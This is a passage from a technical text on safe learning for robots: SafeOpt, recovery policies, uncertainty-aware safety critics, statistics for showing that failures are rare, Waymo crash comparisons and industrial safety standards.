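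### Starting from a setting known to be safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the founding method for learning from a known safe start. SafeOpt is for an engineer who has a list of possible settings for a machine and can test one at a time, getting a noisy score from each test. It searches for the highest-scoring setting without ever testing one whose true score is below a threshold $h$. One of its first applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient. A survey, *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), lists eight later algorithms inspired by SafeOpt.

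Each round has four steps:

1. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar scores, turns the tests so far into a confidence interval for every setting. The interval is narrow near tested settings and wide far from them.
2. The algorithm adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

   where $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the interval at $x$, $d$ is the distance between the two settings, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change.
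3. Within the safe set, it marks the settings that could still turn out to be the best and those whose results could enlarge the set.
4. It tests the marked setting with the widest interval and starts again.

The original version uses one score for both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates the two, because a controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot and break a limit.

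Suppose the delivery robot tests higher speeds on a course where it must stay at least 0.3 metres from the nearest obstacle. The engineers know that 1 m/s is safe. They also believe that an extra 1 m/s reduces the clearance by at most 1 metre, and that each measurement is accurate to within 0.1 metres.

| Speed tested | Measured clearance | Lowest plausible clearance | Highest speed now in the safe set |
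|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.70 m | 1.40 m/s |
| 1.4 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 1.60 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.35 m | 1.65 m/s |

The steps get shorter as the robot approaches the limit, and it finds out roughly where the limit is without crossing it.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting during the run and eventually finds a setting that scores nearly as well as the best one it can safely reach. The proof requires at least one safe setting to start from, a correct value of $L$, a known bound on how irregular the score can be, and limited noise. Without any assumptions about the score, they call the task "hopeless". If the clearance could in fact fall by 3 metres for each extra 1 m/s, the second test, at 1.4 m/s, might end in a collision.

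Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a small quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, by tuning two numbers in the controller that moves it sideways. They started with a poor but stable setting and deliberately included in the search range some settings that would certainly cause a crash. In 30 test flights, the algorithm found a controller with a fast, smooth response and never tried a setting below the safety threshold. That threshold ruled out settings that flew significantly worse than the initial one, so crossing it would not necessarily have caused a crash. In a second experiment, with a different controller, the same search without a safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting.

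These flights used intervals of two standard deviations, which roughly limit the risk of each test rather than of the whole run. If the model is right, a setting at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and 30 independent tests at the edge would have about an even chance of including at least one unsafe setting. Many of the flights tested settings further inside the safe set, so the actual risk was probably much lower.

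SafeOpt scales poorly because it keeps an interval for every setting on a finite list. With 100 values per parameter, the drone's two parameters give 10,000 settings, six parameters give a trillion, and a neural network has thousands of parameters or more. The number of tests needed for SafeOpt's guarantee also grows with the number of settings it can reach. For ten reachable settings, with noise and target accuracy both a tenth of the score's typical size, Sui and colleagues' formula gives more than 1,900 tests, even before multiplying by two further factors greater than 1. The 30 drone flights show that SafeOpt can work with far fewer tests on a very small problem.

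SafeOpt also needs a score that gets worse before a failure happens. Clearance meets this requirement, but a score that only records whether the robot got through the crowd safely does not, because a safe trip scores the same whether the risk of failure was 1% or 0.01%.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

After each test flight, the drone returns to its starting position. A robot exploring unfamiliar ground may be unable to return, because it can enter a place that does not damage it but has no exit. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to skiing into a valley that has no lift. They require that the robot, if recalled at a random moment, be able to get home with at least a chosen probability.

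The rule requires a single plan for getting home that works often enough across all the maps the robot considers possible. Suppose the robot knows that the way home from some place is either left or right but has no idea which. It shouldn't go there, even though a way home certainly exists, because no single plan would work often enough. Planning on an average of the possible maps isn't enough to satisfy the rule. Safety can also depend on how often the robot uses a state, so the rule has to apply to whole policies, not just to a list of forbidden states.

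Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy satisfies the rule is NP-hard, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It first finds the best way home from every state, with a deduction for each move whose result is uncertain. Then it picks the most informative exploration policy that keeps the chance of return high enough. In a simple grid world, the deduction was about twice as large as necessary, so the robot was more cautious than the rule required.

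They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using real terrain data. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so a crater was easy to enter and hard to leave. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell:

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
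| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others gathered more than twice as much information. No rover could be guaranteed to return on this terrain. Lowering the required probability of return from 98% to 70% yielded 4.7 times as much information, but a 30% chance of losing the rover is a large risk to take for a map.

Later work combined the two approaches. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) builds up a safe set as SafeOpt does, but includes a state only if the robot can reach it safely and get back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to settings where the same action can have different results.

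### Recovery policies

These methods need a manageable list of settings or states, which a robot arm that works from camera images doesn't have. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies instead. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy only tries to get away from danger. A third network, the *safety critic*, decides which of them acts by estimating the discounted probability of a future violation,

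$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. This is a safety filter whose parts the robot learns from data.

The critic learns from recorded violations before the robot starts the task. People can stage these violations under supervision, or the violations can come from the robot's own mistakes in earlier tasks. The critic and the recovery policy then keep learning alongside the task policy. When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had led to it. Otherwise, the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes that action, and might keep proposing it.

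In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. It was about three times more efficient on a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

### A critic that estimates its own uncertainty

A safety critic can be confidently wrong about situations that its data did not cover. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, therefore train a critic that also estimates how much evidence it has. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers. The first, $m$, gives the estimated risk after a function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The other three give the uncertainty,

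$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\nu$ stands for the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how noisy the risk values are. If α is 3 and β is 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 when ν is 10 and 0.5 when ν is 1. Training penalises the network for claiming strong evidence for predictions that turn out to be far off.

On the paper's real-robot task, the recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. In the example above, an action with an estimated risk of 5% would therefore still be blocked if ν were 1. Computing the uncertainty takes only one pass through one network, or about 2.6 milliseconds on the robot. A group of five critics, the usual way to detect unreliable predictions, takes about 8.2 milliseconds.

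The critic learns from recorded runs in which a person has marked the first moment of failure, and training carries the risk estimate back to earlier steps. The recovery policy learns beforehand from runs in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures, with 200 runs on the real arm and 150 for each simulated task. The task policy starts with 50 successful demonstrations.

In the first simulated task, the arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the others. In the second, it carries a nut to a peg and fits it on. In the real task, a Franka Research 3 arm picks up a USB connector and plugs it into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with four methods. Two have no safety mechanism: SERL, a system for training real robots, and SAC, a standard learning algorithm. The third, SAC-C, adds a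 penalty for violations. The fourth, SQRL-style recovery, uses the same recovery policy as SEVI, but its critic estimates only risk.

| Method | Blocks: success | Blocks: unsafe events | Nut: success | Nut: unsafe events | USB: success | USB: unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 67% | 270 | 52% | 450 | 71% | 56 |
| SAC | 63% | 298 | 49% | 467 | 61% | 49 |
| SAC-C | 71% | 281 | 55% | 410 | 70% | 37 |
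| SQRL-style recovery | 75% | 220 | 61% | 358 | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 77% | 234 | 63% | 360 | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI | 81% | 154 | 67% | 310 | 83% | 15 |

Success is measured for the final policy, while unsafe events are counted during training. The USB figures are averages over three training sessions of three hours each, and the simulated figures over five runs.

SERL and SQRL-style recovery produced about equally good policies for the USB task, but SERL had 60% more unsafe events during training. The quality of a finished policy is therefore a poor guide to how safely the robot learned it. SEVI had the fewest unsafe events in all three tasks, and most of its advantage comes from its uncertainty estimate. Without that estimate, SEVI did about as well as SQRL-style recovery.

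SEVI still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes on the real robot, compared with about every 3 minutes for SERL. That may be tolerable for a USB connector, but not for a robot among people. Shithil and Liu state that their method does not guarantee zero violations. When they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82% under normal conditions. Varying both thresholds by 20% changed success little, but they don't report the effect on the number of unsafe events.

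The count also leaves out the failures that the researchers collected before training began. Setting the thresholds took 50 failed runs per task, in addition to those used to train the critic. SEVI had 41 fewer unsafe events per USB session than SERL, so it takes two sessions to offset those 50. Failures that a person stages carefully may do less damage than those of an exploring robot, but the method prevents some failures and moves others to an earlier stage.

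In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach with a world model that predicts violations a few steps ahead. In three tasks on a real arm, including pushing fragile objects near a wall, they report 73.1% fewer failures that required human intervention and 11.3% better performance. Their recovery policy also learns from demonstrations and stays fixed during training on the robot, because they had too little failure data to keep improving it safely.

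### Simulators, accidents and near misses

A simulator can produce any number of failures without damaging a robot, but only the kinds its programmers included, and only under its simulated physics. The air-hockey arm of Liu and colleagues scored far less often on the real table than in simulation, and needed about a day of real practice to close most of the gap. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a paper on robot hands with many joints, makes the same point about tasks where slight differences in contact or finger timing decide the outcome. Simulation reduces practice on the real robot, but a new hand or task still requires some. Simulation can be more useful as a starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that it can often provide the safe but mediocre first setting that SafeOpt needs.

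Recorded accidents can be hard to learn from. A critic like the one in Recovery RL needs the robot's sensor readings and actions at each step before the accident, which a written report doesn't contain. The data must also come from a similar enough machine, since a speed that makes one robot tip over may be harmless for another.

Near misses do less damage than failures, and a robot can learn most from them when it can measure how close it came to failing. All the clearances in the speed example come from safe runs, yet they show where the danger begins. Measuring clearance could also help the delivery robot in the crowd if trips with close encounters were the most likely to end in its destruction. But its distance from pedestrians on ordinary trips would be little help in estimating the risk that someone destroys it deliberately and without warning.

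### A person at the controls

A robot can also learn from a person who watches it and takes over before something breaks. This works best when the robot is slow. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot with the better brakes needs 1 metre to stop. If its supervisor takes a second to react, it travels another 2 metres first, so the supervisor has to recognise the danger while the robot is still at least 3 metres from it.

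Constant supervision takes a lot of a person's time, so recent work tries to learn more from each takeover. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* trains a network to predict when a person would take over, so one intervention can make the robot more careful in similar situations later. But the network learns the supervisor's judgement, so it can also learn to expect takeovers where there is no danger and miss dangers the supervisor tends to overlook.

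*UniIntervene* (2026) describes a system that detects trouble and recovers on its own where possible, leaving the rest to a person. The researchers tested it on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting computer memory, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Its recovery behaviour stays fixed while the task policy changes. The follow-up paper, *UniIntervene++* (2026), suggests that people still had to step in because the changing policy got into kinds of trouble that the fixed recovery behaviour did not cover. The newer system adapts its interventions during training and averaged 89.67% success on the five tasks. People took over mainly at the beginning, when the policy was still poor.

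Both papers measure human effort as the share of training steps under human control. This is a good measure of labour but not of safety, because the share is also low when a supervisor isn't watching and misses failures. Assessing safety would also require counting failures during training.

### The price of caution

A robot that moves only in small steps from what it knows to be safe may never find the best policy. Suppose the delivery robot's suspension shakes between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s, making the robot swerve too close to obstacles, but runs smoothly at 2.5 m/s. SafeOpt will not reach 2.5 m/s if the steps it can show to be safe are too short to cross the unsafe speeds. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it could safely reach, not the best one overall.

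A search can also stop early because of a fixable flaw in its design. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a rule focused on finding the best setting can stop enlarging the safe set before it contains the best setting within reach. The proposed algorithm therefore combines this rule with one that looks for ways to enlarge the set.

Caution can improve performance. The cautious Mars rovers explored more than the reckless one, and SEVI had the highest success rates as well as the fewest unsafe events, perhaps because a robot learns little while it is stuck or waiting for a reset. Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions with recovery actions speeds up improvement if safe actions are better for the task on average. That assumption is plausible when the risk is breaking the object that the robot has to push, but it is false for a single trip through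 the crowd, where the risky route earns 9.1 points more.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose the delivery robot comes to an underpass it has never entered. In one possible city, the underpass is a five-step shortcut, worth 95 points a trip. In another, it leads to a flight of stairs that destroys the robot. Everything the robot has experienced so far is the same in both cities, so any learning algorithm must enter with the same probability, $q$, in both. Its chance of finding the shortcut in the first city is therefore $q$, and so is its chance of destroying the robot in the second. The only way to rule out destruction is never to enter, which also rules out finding the shortcut.

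The argument applies to every algorithm because it depends only on what the robot can know before it acts. To do better, the robot needs information that distinguishes the cities in advance, such as a map or a camera view of the stairs. The camera view helps only if the robot already knows what stairs look like and that they are dangerous.

Going in slowly avoids the problem only if the danger gives some warning, and SafeOpt makes the same kind of assumption about its scores. Stopping at the entrance also relies on prior knowledge, because an engineer has to know that it is safe to stand still there. An uncertainty estimate like SEVI's can make the robot turn back at the entrance, but the robot then misses the shortcut in the first city and still relies on a recovery policy trained on earlier near-failures.

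Prior knowledge can also be a probability. Suppose engineers put the chance of stairs at 5% and the robot has 1,000 trips left. If it tries the underpass and keeps using it when it turns out to be safe, it earns 0.95 × 95,000 = 90,250 points on average, compared with 80,000 on the safe route. A robot that maximises its expected lifetime return would try the underpass at any risk below about 16%. A designer who allows a risk of at most 1% would keep the robot on the safe route and give up 10,250 points on average, which may be reasonable if a falling robot could hit someone on the stairs. The 5% estimate also needs evidence, and if that evidence is the records of other robots in other underpasses, it includes some robots that fell down the stairs.

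## How many trials does it take to show that failure is rare?

A robot that exceeds a risk limit can go many trials with the same test results as one that respects it. Every trip improves an estimate of the average return, but nearly every trip ends well whether the policy is safe or dangerous. The delivery robot, with its 1% risk in the crowd, gets through 50 trips unharmed 61% of the time. A designer who sees no accident in 50 trips with a new policy has therefore learned little about whether it meets a 1% limit.

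### The rule of three

Suppose a robot makes $n$ independent trips with the same failure probability $p$ on each, and never fails. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident, the designer rules out every value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

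By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, it takes about 300 trips without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. A robot that finished a trip every ten minutes, day and night, would need 57 years to complete 3 million trips.

Zeng and Dixit's walking robots succeeded in every trial on flat ground, but with 15 trials per policy, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Fifteen trials can be enough to show that a method reduces failures if the reduction is large. Nakamura and colleagues' filter cut spills from 11 in 15 runs to 4 in 15, a difference so large that it would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

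Good policies often fail the test too. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 300 clean trips only 22% of the time. If it fails once, the designer needs 473 trips in total to support the same claim. Restarting the count at zero after each failure would let any policy pass eventually. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% would need about 1,900 trips on average to complete 300 clean ones in a row, and its owner would lose about 19 machines in the process.

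The rule also assumes that the policy and conditions stay the same. Three hundred trips on dry pavement are poor evidence about ice, and a hundred robots running the same software in the same storm do not provide a hundred independent trials. Retraining changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. A robot that keeps learning on the job may never build a long record for any one policy.

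### Comparing two policies

A designer who changes the objective usually wants to know whether the new policy fails less often than the old one. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials needed per policy is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The designer needs about 4,700 trips per policy to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. If those trips go through the crowd, the comparison destroys about 70 robots.

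Throughput is much easier to compare than rare failure rates. If a sorting robot's success rate rises from 80% to 88% at the same speed, its throughput rises by 10%. The formula gives about 330 trials per policy to detect this change, and failures in those trials only result in dropped parcels. Detecting a halving of a rare failure rate $p_1$ takes about $47/p_1$ trials per policy. That is 4,700 trials if $p_1$ is 1%, about 14 times as many as the throughput comparison needs, and 47 million if $p_1$ is one in a million.

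This limits which objectives are worth choosing. Tightening the delivery robot's limit from 0.5% to 0.4% changes the objective, but confirming that the robot became safer would take about 70,000 trips per policy, too many for anyone to tune a limit that finely from real trips. A very low level of CVaR has the same drawback, because so few episodes fall in the tail that both training and testing have too little data.

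An objective is easier to check if it limits something engineers can measure on every trip, such as clearance, impact force or speed near people. With step-by-step conditions, engineers can also test the parts separately. A few dozen braking tests can show whether the robot stops within a metre, and other tests can show how far away its sensors detect a wall. The strength of this evidence then depends on whether the parts in the model cover every way the robot can fail, which braking tests cannot show, however many are run.

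### Half a millennium of driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

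A fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive many more miles. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. If the fleet were really 20% safer than human drivers, it would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving it. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100 cars. If the fleet were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

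Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They added that the human benchmark had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, with much of the drop due to better vehicle design, and that such improvements could continue. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American rate had risen again by 2022, to about 1.34. With that rate as the benchmark, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that autonomous cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers.

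### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would still need more than 50 years to drive Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles.

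The published data for the 220.6 million miles to March 2026 break the crashes down by severity. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83–99% |

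The intervals are calculated from the approximate number of Waymo crashes in each row (156, 66 and 3), treating the human benchmark as exact. The last row has the widest interval because it has only three crashes, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers.

These results show that Kalra and Paddock's pessimism is partly out of date. The long distances they calculated are for detecting small improvements, and a large improvement can be detected in far fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million Waymo miles. Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo's most severe class combines them with serious injuries, and showing that the cars meet the 2013 benchmark takes 275 million miles if nobody dies and 435 million if there is one death. Most of this evidence also comes from cars already carrying passengers,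 so it does not refute the claim that test driving cannot prove safety before release.

Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Its 0.71 injury crashes per million miles is barely below the national figure of 0.77 reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. The national figure covers easier roads and leaves out unreported injuries, so Waymo is right to compare its cars with drivers on similar city streets, but its advantage then depends on the accuracy of the estimated human crash rate on those streets. Waymo raises that rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, its injury crash rate would still be about 73% lower than the human rate.

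The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers counted only incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 22% of 736 reports from all companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4%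 higher.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections. Some critics say that comparing Waymo with the average car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly shows that automatic braking works. The insurer Swiss Re tested a similar claim with Waymo over 25.3 million miles. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases.

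Koopman's objection has had more force since November 2026. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California barred the company's robotaxis from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and, a day later, another tried to get round police cars holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The low crash rate on city streets may be accurate, but it could not have revealed a problem on freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes.

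For other driverless fleets, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate because the companies don't have to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types. This can show that a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but not that the fleet has few crashes overall.

### Getting by with fewer trials

Engineers have several ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for them, and each replaces trials with an assumption.

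In *importance sampling*, they make dangerous conditions more common in testing and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a cyclist cuts across the delivery robot's path on 1 trip in 1,000, and a tenth of these encounters destroy the robot. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and estimating it to within 20% from ordinary trips would take about 960,000 of them. In a simulator, engineers can send a cyclist across on half of the trips, so that 5% end in failure. Each failure then counts for only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of one:

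$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{trip } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Here $P$ is the real probability of the conditions $x_i$ and $Q$ is their probability in testing. About 1,800 trips now give the same precision. But the engineers have to know how often cyclists really cut across. If cyclists do so twice as often as assumed, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many trips the engineers simulate. The engineers also have to know which conditions are dangerous. If a loose kerbstone destroys the robot on another 1 trip in 10,000, the 1,800 trips will most likely include no such accident, and the estimate will miss half of the risk.

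Simulation can also estimate a crash rate directly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator whose traffic imitates real road users. Over about 6,000 test episodes, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with about once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. The planner received the true position of everything around it, so the figure excludes perception errors. A crash rate this high is easy to measure, but a planner that crashed as rarely as a person would have to drive over 2,000 times as far in simulation to produce as many crashes.

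To find failures faster, engineers can let an optimiser control the simulated pedestrians and reward it whenever the robot crashes. A few hundred runs may then reveal a weakness that random traffic would take years to expose. This search shows how the robot can fail, but not how often it would. Finding no failures is reassuring only if the simulator contains the real dangers and the search was good enough to find them.

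*Sequential tests* save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose a failure rate of 1% is unacceptable and the designer hopes for 0.1%. After every trip, the designer calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 0.1% failure rate than at 1%. A trip without failure multiplies this ratio by 1.009, and a failure divides it by about 10. The designer approves the policy when the ratio reaches 16 and rejects it when the ratio falls below 0.21, which keeps the chance of approving a policy with a 1% failure rate to about 5%. One failure in the first 83 trips is enough for rejection, so more than half of the policies with a 1% failure rate are rejected by then.

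The test saves much less when the policy is good, because even a record with no failures takes 307 trips to reach 16. Its main benefit is that fewer robots are lost to bad policies. It relies on the designer fixing the stopping rule beforehand and not changing the policy during the test.

Near misses are more frequent than failures, so measuring their rate takes fewer trips. Suppose the robot passes within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian on 10% of trips, within 20 centimetres on 1% and within 10 centimetres on 0.1%. If the pattern continues, it touches someone on 0.01% of trips, and an engineer can estimate that from about 1,000 trips without any contact. This estimate will be too high if the robot brakes hard at 15 centimetres, and too low if its sensor has a blind spot at close range.

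Waymo's figures show how far off such an extrapolation can be. In the human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, about nine of Waymo's 156 injury crashes would have been that severe, but only three were. Here the extrapolation overestimates the number of severe crashes, but it would underestimate it for a machine that avoided minor crashes and still had the worst ones.

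### Failure rates per hour in safety standards

Makers of industrial machinery have worked with numerical targets for rare failures for a long time. The standard ISO 13849 covers *safety functions*, such as an emergency stop or a light curtain that halts a machine when someone reaches in. It defines five performance levels by the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to do its job. The rule of three gives the testing time that each would take:

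| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 (3.4 years) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million (114 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,425 years) |

If the delivery robot's trip through the crowd takes ten minutes, its 1% risk is 0.06 per hour, 600 times the upper limit of level a. Waymo's three severe crashes are equivalent to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an assumed 25 miles per hour. That rate would fall within level d, as would the upper end of its 95% interval, though only just. The comparison is loose, because a safety function can fail without hurting anyone and a car can crash with every part working. It still gives an idea of how much evidence is required, since the estimate for Waymo's learned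 driver is based on 220 million miles.

Manufacturers calculate a light curtain's failure rate from the known failure rates of its relays, sensors and circuits, and from how well it detects its own faults, rather than running it for 342 years. No such calculation exists for a neural network. Its errors come from what it learned, so it can make the same mistake every time the same situation arises, even if no part has worn out.

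Engineers therefore seldom rely on a learned policy alone to meet these targets. They add a simpler safety function, such as a laser scanner that cuts the robot's power when anything comes too close. If the policy creates a dangerous situation at most once in 100 hours, and the scanner fails to respond to at most one in 10,000 such situations, then a dangerous situation goes unstopped at most once in a million hours. About 300 hours without a dangerous situation can support the claim about the policy, and the scanner's maker can support the claim about the scanner by calculation.

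Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the scanner works as reliably in the situations the policy creates as it does elsewhere. Fog might blind the robot's cameras and scanner together, and a policy that drives too fast may leave too little room to stop. Cutting the power also gives no protection if the robot is a humanoid that then falls over, which is one difficulty in writing standards for such robots.

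## Which objective suits which task?

A robot usually needs more than one objective, because different things can go wrong in the same job. The delivery robot can arrive late, crack a wheel or knock someone over, and an objective that handles late parcels well may handle injuries badly. The designer can take each kind of event separately and ask six questions about it:

1. Can someone undo the damage cheaply?
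2. Can the loss have a price, and do the people who bear it set that price?
3. Is the harm yes-or-no, or does it come in degrees?
4. Does any policy avoid it altogether?
5. How often will robots repeat the task, and how many robots are there?
6. Will the robot learn on real hardware?

### What the answers decide

If someone can easily undo the damage, the event is a miss, and an objective based on average performance handles it well. Whether an event counts as a miss can change as robots improve. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a controller that lets a humanoid called Tiangong 3.0 walk, run and get up after a fall. The researchers kicked the standing robot 47 times. Five kicks did not bring it down, and eight triggered a hardware protection that ended the trial. In the other 34 trials, the robot fell with its controller still running and got up every time. A fall on open ground is therefore mostly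 a miss for this robot, though the same fall onto a person would be a failure.

Irreversible damage may still have a price. The delivery robot's owner knows what a replacement costs, so a penalty equal to that cost gives the right trade-off, and comparing it with the 910-point threshold shows which route the penalty favours. The price is most credible when the person who sets it also pays it, but a pedestrian who gains nothing from the delivery has not agreed to any price.

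Harm to people often comes in degrees. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that many applications make contact with people unavoidable or even desirable, and describes studies of pain and injury thresholds that used volunteers, crash-test dummies and cadavers. CVaR can use such data. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Service Robots to Minimize Risk of Patient Falls* (2020) simulates a hospital robot bringing a walking frame to a patient, and compares plans by the average and the CVaR of a fall-risk score. The risk-aware plans reduced the number of rare, high-scoring events, though not drastically, because a walking frame gives limited help.

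If some policy avoids the failure altogether, the designer can require zero risk and lose only some output. If every useful policy carries some risk, a complete ban would keep the robot out of use, so someone has to choose a permitted probability of failure. Rearranging the work can change which case applies. A two-legged robot can fall under any policy, but it cannot topple onto people who are further away than its own height.

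| Objective | Can someone undo the damage? | Can those who bear the loss price it? | Form of the harm | Does a policy without failures exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Yes | Yes, as lost time | Either | Makes no difference |
| Penalty | No | Yes | Either | Makes no difference |
| CVaR | No | They can only rank its severity | In degrees | No |
| Chance constraint | No | No | Yes-or-no | No |
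| Step-by-step safety | No | No | Either | Yes, and engineers can model the danger |

The answers to the last two questions do not affect which row applies. The number of robots and repetitions determines how small the permitted risk must be, and if the robot learns on hardware, any limit must hold during training as well as afterwards.

The delivery robot needs several objectives at once. The throughput objective should account for late parcels, and a penalty should account for cracked wheels. The robot also needs a braking-distance rule that applies at every step for pedestrians its sensors can detect. A chance constraint can cover the remaining risk, such as a child who runs out from behind a van.

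### Picking and folding

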